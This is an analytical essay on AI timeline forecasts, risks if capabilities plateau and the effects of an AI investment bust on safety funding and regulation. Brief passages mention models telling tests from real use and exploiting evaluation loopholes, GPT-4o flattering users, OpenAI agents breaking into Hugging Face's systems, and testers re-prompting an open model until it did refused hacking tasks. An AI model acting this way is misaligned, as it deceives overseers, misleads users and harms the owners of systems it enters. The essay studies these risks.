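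The Argument is less critical of Zitron's early work. In 2024 he argued that AI was expensive and not very useful, so its developers would run out of money unless the models improved a great deal. His reasoning was sound, but the models did improve. By 2026 he was relying more on accusations of fraud. For example, he suspected that OpenAI counts free usage as revenue, though he admitted he couldn't prove it. Anthropic has since reported its revenue in a securities filing, where a false figure could lead to prosecution, so a similar accusation against Anthropic is now harder to believe.

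Luu notices that Zitron has made fewer predictions with specific dates over time, perhaps because so many failed. This makes it harder for Zitron's readers to tell when he is wrong.

### How *AI 2027* has fared

When Kokotajlo and colleagues reviewed their scenario's predictions for 2025, they estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast $18 billion. But the best score on a standard programming benchmark in mid-2025 was 74.5%, well below the predicted 85%.

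By August 2026 the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%, according to AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Part of the rise may have come about because the authors dropped some older predictions from the comparison. They admitted that their account of mid-2026 was mostly wrong about China, whose government had not merged the country's leading AI projects as it does in the story.

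Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecasts moved a long way in both directions. The table gives the dates by which they thought there was a 50% chance of AI that matches top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. The first three rows come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half reported in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

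| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

In January 2026, several newspapers reported that the predicted date had moved later. It had, but by less than the articles implied, because reporters compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the median date in the new one.

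METR's study of Anthropic then led forecasters to move their dates much earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI now makes progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast, a speed-up that comes five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive model. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

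A sceptic could fairly say that forecasts which shift by two or three years within months are poor guides to a particular date, but anyone can see how far they shifted and which evidence caused the shift. The forecasters now think an AI good enough to replace all of a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Lunt predicts that people will still be doing some of that research at the end of 2027.

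## Safety risks that remain if capabilities stop improving

If AI capabilities stopped improving after December 2026, superintelligence would no longer be a near-term worry, but existing systems could still do a lot of damage. On December 1, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described "a significant step up in cyber capability". Two models had just solved the hardest hacking test built by the government's AI Security Institute (AISI), according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Even without further progress, these abilities would spread to many more people.

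### How dangerous abilities would spread

First, other developers would catch up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that on December 3, the best open-weight model was at a level a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an average lag of four months in early 2026, but six to seven months for hacking ability in October. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates the hacking lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

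These estimates may be too short. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions are harder to train for. *What comes next with open models*, from the AI research newsletter Interconnects, gives a range of 6 to 18 months. Closed developers may also have stronger unreleased models.

Open models remain behind because the leading closed models keep improving, a situation Interconnects calls "perpetual catch-up". If the leaders stopped improving in December 2026 and open models took as long to catch up as they do now, they would probably match the leaders during 2027, or by mid-2028 on the longest estimate. After that, measuring the lag in days would be misleading. By Raschka's method, an open model equal to the best closed one would count as four years behind in December 2030, because a closed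 model had first reached that score in 2026.

AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models before attackers get equally good ones without safeguards. Each advance currently gives defenders a new head start. If capabilities stopped improving, defenders would lose their last head start within a year or two, though they would also have no new AI abilities to prepare for.

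The cost of running models would fall too. In AISI's tests, one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $46 with the open model GLM-5.2, which got equally far. An attempt with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost about $1.19 but got less far. If the compute that a dollar buys kept growing 1.5-fold a year, the $46 attempt would cost about $9 after four years.

Size still limits who can run the best open models at home. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Raschka found to be 93 days behind, takes up about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). But criminals can rent computers, and Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year.

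Safeguards on closed models would then matter less. A company that runs its own model can monitor users, ban accounts or withdraw the model, but it can't do any of this to a copy on someone else's computer. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers asked again until it complied. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws. Safeguards on closed models would still stop careless or casual misuse, but a determined attacker could switch to an open model.

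Some open developers delay releases or limit what their models can do for safety reasons. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot deliberately reduced that model's ability to write exploits. Such restraint works best while few developers are near the frontier. If capabilities stopped improving, more developers would reach the frontier every year, and a single careless one could undermine the others' precautions.

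Open models aren't guaranteed to catch up. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that their future depends more on economics than on ability. An investment bust could delay the catch-up by years. But once one developer has paid for an open model that catches up, anyone can copy it.

### Cyberattacks

Attackers are already using open models. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers combine software written for security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. In one attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker named the target and told the model to find a way in, and within 90 minutes it had found and exploited a flaw.

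An unreliable model can be good enough for cybercrime. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that attackers can fail repeatedly and still profit. If each attempt costs $46 and a success earns $10,000, an attacker breaks even with one success in about 217 attempts. At $9 an attempt, one in about 1,100 is enough. A criminal gang can therefore use a model that fails too often for a law firm, because each failure costs the gang very little. AI products could keep disappointing honest customers while the same models made crime cheaper.

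AI has also greatly increased the number of known security flaws. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly published flaws by November 13. Another tracker counted 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck thinks AI-assisted searching explains most of the increase, and finds that attackers still exploit about 1.4% of flaws.

When the number of flaws doubles and the share exploited stays constant, the number exploited also doubles. Google, which counts far fewer flaws as exploited, found 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*). The yearly rate therefore rose by about two-thirds.

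Fixing software flaws is harder to speed up than finding them. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations a powerful model to search important software. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) shows that by November 2 the project's public ledger listed 37,966 findings but only 217 fixes. The ledger understates the benefit because it leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft fix in their own products, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out. But Anthropic acknowledges a shortage of people in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), which says the company's staff had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws.

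AI can also write fixes for security flaws, though not yet dependably. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* tested two models on six complicated flaws and found a low success rate. Many fixes passed the tests but blocked only some of the possible attacks. The six flaws were unusually difficult, and newer models may do better.

### Whether defenders gain from time

If AI stopped improving, defenders would gain a big advantage, because the best models could find only a limited number of flaws in a given program. Suppose a program starts with 1,000 flaws that today's AI can find. Each year its maintainers fix 40% of those that remain, and new code adds 50. If AI kept improving, it might also reveal 300 older flaws a year that earlier models had missed.

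| Software | Findable flaws at the start | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintained, AI frozen | 1,000 | 440 | 193 | 130 |
| Maintained, AI improving | 1,000 | 920 | 885 | 876 |
| Never updated, AI frozen | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The numbers above are invented. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has shown how quickly a well-staffed team can work in practice. It fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after gaining access to Anthropic's Mythos model, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla concludes in *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders can finally win "decisively".

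The problem is the last row of the table. Many hospitals, factories and town halls run old software that nobody updates, and attacks on it would get cheaper every year. Fixing flaws elsewhere can make this worse, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox fixes into working exploits before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. Anthropic found that Mythos could build exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes.

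*UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC expects defenders, who control their own systems, to keep the "structural advantage", but warns that they could waste it. Britain is spending £130 million on two AI defence projects, yet the NCSC says that standard precautions would prevent nearly all the recent AI-assisted attacks it has seen. Organisations that have neglected those precautions for years might continue to do so during a plateau. The most likely result is that well-maintained software becomes very secure while neglected systems suffer more attacks.

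Open models can also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a breach. A critic quoted in the article replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. If AI capabilities stopped improving, that difference would shrink because the gang would eventually run out of new tactics that AI could supply, but the hospital would still have to replace its old equipment.

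### Biological weapons

Biological misuse is harder to judge. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. That doesn't show that a novice could succeed, since making a weapon also takes materials and practical laboratory skill. But CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models CAISI compared it with. If open models as capable as today's best closed ones had equally weak safeguards, many more people could get help with biological weapons without anyone noticing.

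AI's unreliability gives more protection against attacks that require laboratory work than against hacking. A failed experiment wastes weeks and may injure the person doing it, so an attacker can't make a thousand attempts. However, a single success could kill a great many people, and no software update can protect them as it can protect computers. If the chance of such an attack were a constant 0.5% a year, the chance of at least one over 20 years would be about 10% (1 - 0.995^20).

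A plateau would therefore reduce the danger only if governments used the time to build defences. They could require DNA synthesis companies to screen every order, monitor sewage for new diseases and prepare to produce vaccines faster. A Bright Winter, by Özcan and colleagues, assumes some of this, with international rules making the supply of biological materials more secure. It also assumes that specialised biological models still can't accurately simulate particular viral mutations. That second assumption might not hold, because such models learn from biological data and could keep improving after language models had stalled.

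### Unreliable systems and lost skills

Organisations could also do serious harm by giving AI work that it never becomes good enough to do alone. If progress continues, better models may correct the mistakes of earlier ones, so removing experienced staff too soon might cause problems for only a few years. In a plateau, however, the AI would need expert supervision indefinitely.

The shortage of experts would appear late. Suppose a hospital group stops training radiologists in 2027 because AI reads most scans, and a radiologist needs ten years to become good enough to check the AI's readings. The group would notice little until 2037, when it would first have no newly experienced radiologists to replace those retiring. If it resumed training that year, the first new experts would be ready in 2047.

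People who keep their jobs can lose skills as well. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had adopted AI to help find bowel growths. When the doctors worked without it, they found growths in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before the clinics adopted AI. The study was observational, so differences between the patients could explain part of the fall. If the effect is real, a clinic that lost its software because the supplier went bankrupt would find fewer growths than if it had never used the software.

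If a model stayed the same for several years, users could learn which jobs it does badly, and organisations could share lists of its known failures. But attackers would learn its weaknesses too. If thousands of companies used the same model to approve payments, a trick that fooled it once could work at each company until it changed its checks.

### More time for alignment research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. Developers now often replace a model before researchers finish studying it. In a plateau, researchers could study one generation of models for years, and universities could examine open models as capable as the best closed ones. AISI already uses open-weight models for some of its safety research. Regulators would have time to agree on tests before they became obsolete.

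Today's models have many of the faults that researchers want to understand. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A method that reliably exposed this behaviour would be valuable even if AI never improved again. Some models are also better than most people at mathematics and programming, so researchers can already practise supervising AI whose work they can't easily follow.

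The main uncertainty is whether such methods would work on later systems. A technique for detecting deception might depend on how current models represent information, and could fail on models with a different design. Researchers who spend years working with weaker systems may also learn little about one that can plan far better than its supervisors. The case for extra time is therefore strongest for problems today's models already have.

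A delay in advanced AI doesn't necessarily lead to more safety research. If advanced AI were three years away, 1,000 researchers could do 3,000 person-years of work. If a plateau delayed it to seven years but 600 of them left the field, the remaining 400 would do only 2,800. The extra years could still help with work that has to happen in sequence, such as long trials. But a plateau would probably reduce public concern, which would put less pressure on companies to adopt whatever the researchers discovered.

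### A sudden end to the plateau

A plateau could end abruptly if someone invented a much better training method. Chips would have kept improving in the meantime. If the amount of compute a dollar buys grew 1.5-fold a year, it would be about 58 times as large after ten years, so developers could apply the new method on a huge scale almost at once. A longer plateau could therefore end in a larger jump in capabilities.

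Real breakthroughs have usually taken longer to matter than the one in Decentralised Mayhem, which a rival matches after four months. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, and GPT-3 followed after about three years of scaling. But developers who made a breakthrough after a plateau would start with far more computing power and AI agents that could already write most of the code.

A sudden jump after a plateau could be more dangerous than the same progress spread over ten years, because companies and governments would have had less practice with intermediate systems. Keeping some evaluators and emergency plans would be worthwhile even after several years of little progress. A small team that tested unusual new models could give governments a few months' warning at little cost.

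### If advanced AI takes decades

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Toby Ord argues that people working long before a danger arrives know less about what form it will take, so their detailed solutions may address the wrong problem. He recommends that they concentrate on choosing a good direction, improving their skills and helping the field grow, and leave more of the specific work until later. On that reasoning, a long plateau would be a good time to train researchers and study basic questions about how AI systems form goals.

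*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) argues that restricting access to a capability becomes less practical as more developers acquire it. It therefore recommends that governments also reduce the harm the capability can do, by making misuse harder, protecting likely targets and preparing to repair the damage. This approach suits a plateau particularly well, because today's dangerous capabilities would become common but would stop changing.

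Zhuo and colleagues want defenders to build AI agents that can hack, and to use them only in closed, audited test environments. The agents would find weaknesses, and their developers would use the results to train other agents that can only defend. This could help organisations whose software has never had an expert review. It would also create more powerful hacking tools that someone could steal, so the case for building them is stronger once attackers have similar tools.

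### Rules based on training compute

Several laws use training compute to identify models that need special attention. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10^26. These thresholds made sense while the largest training runs produced the most capable models, and developers can estimate compute before training begins.

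In a plateau, the compute thresholds would gradually miss dangerous models. If better algorithms kept cutting the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds a year, training a model as capable as one that took 10^26 operations in 2026 would take about 1.2 × 10^24 in 2030, which is below both limits. Even if efficiency improved only 1.5-fold a year, the compute needed would fall below the European limit in about six years. Developers can also train a small model on a larger one's answers, which transfers some of the larger model's abilities for much less compute.

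The thresholds would also cover more harmless models. As chips got cheaper, a training run of 10^26 operations that cost $100 million in 2026 would cost about $20 million in 2030, which many ordinary companies could afford. If larger runs no longer produced more capable models, exceeding the threshold would mostly indicate how much a developer had spent.

Lowering the compute limits would catch the small dangerous models but many more harmless ones. Regulators could instead test directly for dangerous abilities, such as turning a published fix into a working exploit. A plateau would make this easier, because the same tests would remain useful for years. Regulators could still use compute to help decide which models to test first. The European Commission can already designate a model below the limit on other grounds.

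Governments could also regulate companies by their size or spending on AI research. This works while a few large companies lead, but much less well once dozens of smaller ones can match them. Regulating developers also couldn't recall the open models already in circulation, so governments would have to rely increasingly on protecting the likely targets.

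## What a bust would do to AI companies, safety work and regulation

An investment bust would leave fewer AI companies, and the survivors would have less money for anything that didn't bring in revenue. Independent AI safety research could lose funding at the same time, because more and more of its donors' wealth is in AI shares. Analysts and campaigners disagree about whether governments would then regulate AI more strictly or stop taking it seriously.

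### Failures, mergers and cheap chips

Neoclouds, which borrow to buy chips and rent them out, would probably fail first. Lenders began to pull back in autumn 2026. *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026) reports that worldwide AI debt issuance fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. In October Elon Musk warned that more than 200 neoclouds faced "guppy-level death" (Osmonbekov, 2026). Musk has a stake in this, since SpaceX had just borrowed $40 billion for chips and would gain from weaker competitors.

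Feeley (2026) explains in *Are the Neoclouds Done?* that neoclouds are fragile because their chips lose value faster than the companies repay the loans secured on them. Suppose a neocloud borrows $80 million against $100 million of chips and repays $16 million a year. If the chips lose 40% of their value each year, after one year they are worth $60 million and the company still owes $64 million. A lender would then have good reason to refuse a new loan. Feeley expects companies with strong credit to buy failed neoclouds' sites at a discount, mainly for their power connections.

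The neoclouds' customers wouldn't necessarily lose service. An expert quoted in *What happens if your neocloud fails?* (Kulp, 2026) says the data centres would still exist, though probably with new owners and different prices.

Big developers would be more likely to merge than to disappear. A commenter on the forum post *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* suggests that a failing OpenAI might become part of Microsoft. One company can also take over much of another without a formal merger, as Microsoft did in 2024 when it hired most of the staff of Inflection, an AI start-up, and paid to license its models. US competition law sometimes allows an otherwise illegal merger if the company for sale is about to fail. With fewer developers, it might be easier to agree on safety limits, but each survivor would have more power over customers and governments.

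A developer short of cash could cut research faster than it could cut the cost of serving customers. Suppose it earns $40 billion a year and spends $20 billion on serving customers, $30 billion on research and training, and $5 billion on everything else. If investors stop covering the $15 billion gap, the developer could close it by halving its spending on research and training. Another commenter on the post similarly argues that AI companies can reduce training and research at short notice, so a slowdown would mostly hurt cloud companies. This argument was more reassuring in 2025 than it is now, since Anthropic could escape much of its $895 billion in spending commitments only by renegotiating or defaulting.

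Cancelled research would leave chips idle, and their owners would rent them out cheaply, because once a chip is paid for, any rent above its running costs earns them something. An Nvidia H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling, so at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour its electricity costs roughly 11 cents an hour, and rents could fall a long way. Feeley notes that they fell by 57% between late 2023 and October 2025, even during a boom. After another fall of that size, a university's compute budget would buy 2.3 times as much computing.

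The post warns that researchers freed from the pressure to release products might use the cheap chips to experiment with new designs and find one that learns far more efficiently. This is possible, but they would have trouble paying for the very large runs that show whether a new method still works at scale.

### More money from existing users

Developers that could no longer rely on investors would try to earn more from their existing users, most obviously through advertising. The dot-com crash encouraged internet companies to build businesses on tracking their users, and Ramzanali expects an AI crash to do the same. OpenAI has already moved towards putting adverts in ChatGPT, and some employees resigned in protest.

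People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, so these conversations could be unusually valuable to advertisers. Selling adverts would also give a company a reason to prolong conversations, whereas with a flat subscription it makes more money when a user gets an answer quickly and leaves. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. A company close to bankruptcy might be slower to withdraw such a model if it kept people talking.

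Chatham House expects American developers to raise prices and seek more defence work. Defence contracts would be too small to replace lost investment. The Pentagon's 2025 contracts with four AI companies were worth up to $200 million each, a little over 1% of Anthropic's latest quarterly revenue. Companies may also struggle to raise prices if idle chips make it cheaper for rivals to run open-weight models. They could raise prices most easily for customers who would find it hard to switch, such as a hospital that had built its records system around one model.

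### Safety staff

Technology companies have cut teams that study the harms of their products when money was tight. Meta broke up its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022. Two months later, after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter dismissed nearly all of a team that studied bias in its algorithms. In March 2023, while laying off 10,000 people, Microsoft cut the last members of an ethics and society team that once had about 30.

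All three companies cut many other jobs too, so these cases don't show that safety teams suffer more than others. Microsoft also kept a separate office for responsible AI. Safety teams can also be cut during a boom. In May 2024, OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, less than a year after promising it 20% of the company's compute.

Safety work that customers or laws require would be the least likely to be cut. A developer has commercial reasons to stop its model from cheating on tasks or leaking data, and California already requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks. Research into whether a much more capable future model might deceive its makers has no such protection, and it competes for compute with work that could bring in revenue this year. Shareholders will add to the pressure to put revenue first. Anthropic was founded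 partly out of fear that AI could end humanity, but it has been losing allies in the safety movement, as Nolan (2026) describes in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*.

Some of the people who lost their jobs would be useful elsewhere. Alexander Berger, who runs the foundation Coefficient Giving, says government AI institutes in the United States and Britain have struggled to keep staff. The institutes could hire more easily if companies stopped offering such high pay.

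### Donors who own AI shares

Independent safety researchers depend heavily on a few rich donors. The most important is Berger's foundation, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. The nonprofit in the title is Redwood Research, whose chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI with two METR researchers, investigating how the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems.

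Nobody knows exactly how much donors give to AI safety. The forum post *Anthropic's ownership is like 10% founder* estimates $1.6 billion for nonprofits in 2026, including $1.2 billion from Coefficient Giving. The Coefficient Giving figure looks too high. Berger expects the foundation to give away $2 billion this year, but about half will go to global health charities, leaving around $1 billion for everything else it supports. A separate model, *AI safety philanthropic capital*, uses a stricter definition and implies a total of about $220 million for 2025.

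The collapse of FTX in November 2022 shows how quickly funding for AI safety can disappear. The cryptocurrency exchange's Future Fund, which supported AI safety and other work on long-term risks, had committed about $160 million that year. Its staff resigned within days of the crisis and warned that the fund probably couldn't pay many of the grants it had promised. The bankrupt company also sought to recover past donations, and Effective Ventures, a group of charities, agreed to return almost $27 million.

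After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy offered help to some stranded projects but paused most new commitments in the same field while it worked out what it could afford. Its wealth had shrunk because Meta's shares lost about 64% of their value in 2022. The shares nearly tripled in 2023, which made the recovery much easier. An AI bust would be less serious than FTX's collapse in one respect, because nobody would normally have legal grounds to reclaim money that charities had already received. But it could hurt every major donor at once. Meta is one of the biggest spenders on AI, so the Facebook fortune that funds Open Philanthropy would fall along with fortunes made at Anthropic and OpenAI.

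The next wave of donations is even more exposed. Anthropic's charitable commitments consist of a company fund, shares that employees have pledged, and the company's matching gifts (Canelakes 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). Their value fell from about $156 billion to $144 billion in four days as the share price fell from $95 to $87.64. If the shares then fell by 78%, as the Nasdaq did after 2000, the commitments would be worth about $32 billion.

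Anthropic's seven founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their shares. That pledge was worth nearly $80 billion in late October, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026), and $112 billion at the offering price a few weeks later. The company's filing describes the pledge as voluntary and revocable.

Even after a crash, the total might be enough to fund safety nonprofits until superintelligence arrives. With the founders' pledge included, a 78% fall from $87.64 would leave roughly $58 billion. *Anthropic's ownership is like 10% founder* includes a guess that the founders will spend 17% of their wealth on good safety work. If 15% of the $58 billion went to safety, that would be almost $9 billion, and the same post estimates that funding the nonprofits would cost about $7 billion. Both figures are quick guesses, and the second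 assumes that superintelligence isn't far away.

Timing is a bigger problem. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that nonprofits aren't counting on the money yet. The founders may have to wait until November 2027. If a bust came first, the donors would have to decide whether to give away shares at a fraction of their former price, and some would wait for a recovery. Not all the money is still in shares, however. In February Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion worth, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*

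Evaluators need access as well as money. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* describes how METR found donors outside the usual network so that it wouldn't depend on any single source. But METR tests unreleased models only because the companies let it. A developer worried about its share price would have more reason to refuse, or to redact the results.

Political campaigning for AI safety also relies on company money. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) describes the company's February gift to Public First. By November, Anthropic had given $40 million for the year to a related group, Public First Action. Their main opponent, Leading the Future, planned to spend $125 million in 2026. Its billionaire backers would also lose money in a crash, so it isn't obvious which side a crash would weaken more.

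### Whether politicians would still listen

Leicht argues in *Bubble Politics* that people who warn about rapid AI progress would lose credibility in a crash even if they were right about the technology. Most have spent years telling politicians that AI will be bigger than expected, often citing investment as evidence, and officials have notes from those meetings. Safety rules that make sense only if AI soon becomes extremely powerful would be harder to pass. The government's support for the industry would also look foolish, and populists could dismiss all serious claims about AI as hype.

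Leicht advises experts to keep quiet for a while. Those who kept explaining that the technical trends had continued might be correct, but they would also remind everyone of the old predictions.

*We're not prepared for an AI market crash* treats a crash as the best chance to restrict AI companies. The author expects executives to be short of money and distracted, journalists to turn against them, and the public to be angry about waste and harm. The author agrees with Leicht that warnings about powerful AI would fail to persuade people, and so wants a separate movement of artists, privacy campaigners, religious groups and others who already object to AI for their own reasons. The post leaves the plan for later, so it gives little idea of which restrictions such a broad coalition could agree on.

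One commenter doubts that a crash would cause much outrage, because investors expect some of their bets to fail and people would keep using AI. That seems too dismissive if the crash also wiped out hundreds of thousands of jobs and a large part of people's retirement savings.

Earlier crises led to new laws. Congress separated commercial from investment banking in 1933 and created a regulator for the stock market in 1934. It passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on company accounts in July 2002, days after WorldCom went bankrupt, and the Dodd-Frank Act on financial regulation in 2010. All these laws dealt with finance or accounting, where the losses had come from.

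The dot-com crash is the closest comparison, and it is discouraging for anyone who wants to restrict technology. The Federal Trade Commission asked Congress for an online privacy law in 2000 but dropped the request in 2001 under a new chairman. Congress acted against false accounting but left online tracking largely alone, and tracking became the basis of a huge industry.

Preparation made a difference after the 2008 financial crisis. Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, had proposed a financial consumer protection agency before the crisis, and Congress created one in 2010. In the interview *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts* (Hendrix, 2026), Ramzanali says that many bolder ideas arrived roughly five years too late.

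This history supports Leicht's view of rules aimed at future catastrophes, and the post's view that a crash weakens an industry politically. Congress would probably be willing to regulate AI companies' finances, and perhaps their treatment of users, but limits on training would be much harder to pass. During a recession, politicians might relax rules they thought eliminated jobs. The weakness in Leicht's advice is that Congress might write the main law within two years, while the experts were still keeping quiet. The experts could use that time to talk about present harms, such as AI-assisted hacking, which don't depend on any forecast.

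A bust would give critics of AI more influence, whether or not they were right about the technology. In *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, Scherer argues that politicians have ignored a dangerous bubble because they believe the industry's claims about transformation. Scherer also says that AI brings no measurable productivity gains and cites a 2025 study in which AI slowed programmers down by 19%. That evidence is out of date, but after a crash politicians might trust it because Scherer had been right about the bubble.

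### Ramzanali's proposals

Ramzanali wants Congress to debate its response before a crash, and *After the AI Crash* sets out eight proposals.

| Proposal | Problem it addresses | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Ban circular equity deals, require disclosure of data-centre debt, end state and local subsidies | Hidden links let one company's failure spread | A ban after a crash comes too late to prevent it |
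| Prosecute fraud | Almost no American bankers went to prison after 2008 | Reckless investing usually isn't a crime |
| Buy stranded data centres for a public cloud | Researchers depend on a few cloud companies | Old chips lose value and still cost money to run |
| Fund AI research that benefits the public | Companies would cut research without a quick profit | A recession brings many other demands for money |
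| Expand unemployment insurance, create public jobs, limit workplace surveillance | People lose jobs, and those who remain face closer monitoring | New programmes are expensive and slow to set up |
| Separate AI software companies from chips and data centres | Speculation on models causes overbuilding | Stand-alone developers could fail more easily |
| Regulate chips, cloud computing and models like utilities, with a new agency | A few companies dominate each market | Detailed rules could protect today's leaders |
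| Ban advertising, prices and wages based on surveillance | Companies short of money exploit personal data | Advertising pays for services that people use free |

Disclosure is the strongest part of the first proposal because it would be useful before a crash. Lenders and regulators can't judge undisclosed risks, and even Ramzanali could not find out how much data-centre debt private lenders hold. A ban on circular deals would be harder to write, since suppliers sometimes have good reasons to own part of a customer. The case against subsidies is easier to make. In Missouri, for example, a data centre that creates just ten jobs and costs $25 million can avoid all state and local sales taxes.

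Ramzanali acknowledges that there is no evidence of criminal fraud in AI today, but prosecutors can still make a difference after a crash. They won more than 800 convictions after the savings and loan collapse of the 1980s, when hundreds of small American lenders failed.

The government would have to pay to run a public cloud as well as to buy it. At $60 per megawatt-hour, electricity for a 100-megawatt data centre running all year costs more than $50 million, and staff and replacement chips would add to that. Ramzanali suggests that the national laboratories could run the sites, since they already manage large computers. The government should probably buy only a few sites, each with good network connections and a known group of users. These sites could support the proposed public research, particularly if it included safety research that companies had dropped.

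Help for workers looks affordable if the damage is limited. During the pandemic, Congress added $600 a week to unemployment benefits. In TS Lombard's scenario, 800,000 jobs depend on the building boom, and paying those workers the same supplement for a year would cost about $25 billion. Old computer systems delayed payments during the pandemic, so Ramzanali wants Congress to pay to modernise them now. Finding suitable public work for unemployed programmers would take longer than paying benefits, and many might find other jobs before the new agency opened.

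The proposal to separate software from hardware is inspired by the Glass-Steagall rules of 1933, which split commercial from investment banking. Google would have to sell its cloud and chip businesses, Amazon would split in two, and Nvidia would sell its stakes in AI developers. Ramzanali argues that cloud companies would then have less reason to subsidise AI. But separation could also make it harder for Google to keep funding its models through a crash with its other profits. And separation can prevent some dangerous links between companies without making each company safe. Lehman Brothers, whose failure turned the 2008 crisis into a panic, was already a separate investment bank.

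The case for utility regulation seems stronger for AI chips than for AI models. Ramzanali cites estimates that Nvidia has up to 95% of the AI chip market and that three companies take 88% of the revenue from AI models. Chips look more like a lasting monopoly than models do, because open-weight models give customers an alternative. A rule requiring cloud companies to treat rival developers fairly would be useful after a wave of mergers.

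A ban on targeted advertising would be worth having even if the boom continued, but in a bust it would require struggling companies to give up revenue. Congress could start by banning it in conversations about health or money, and still allow adverts related to the user's current question. Using personal data to set people's wages or prices is harder to defend than targeted advertising, because it doesn't pay for a free service.

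### Bailouts and who controls the rescued companies

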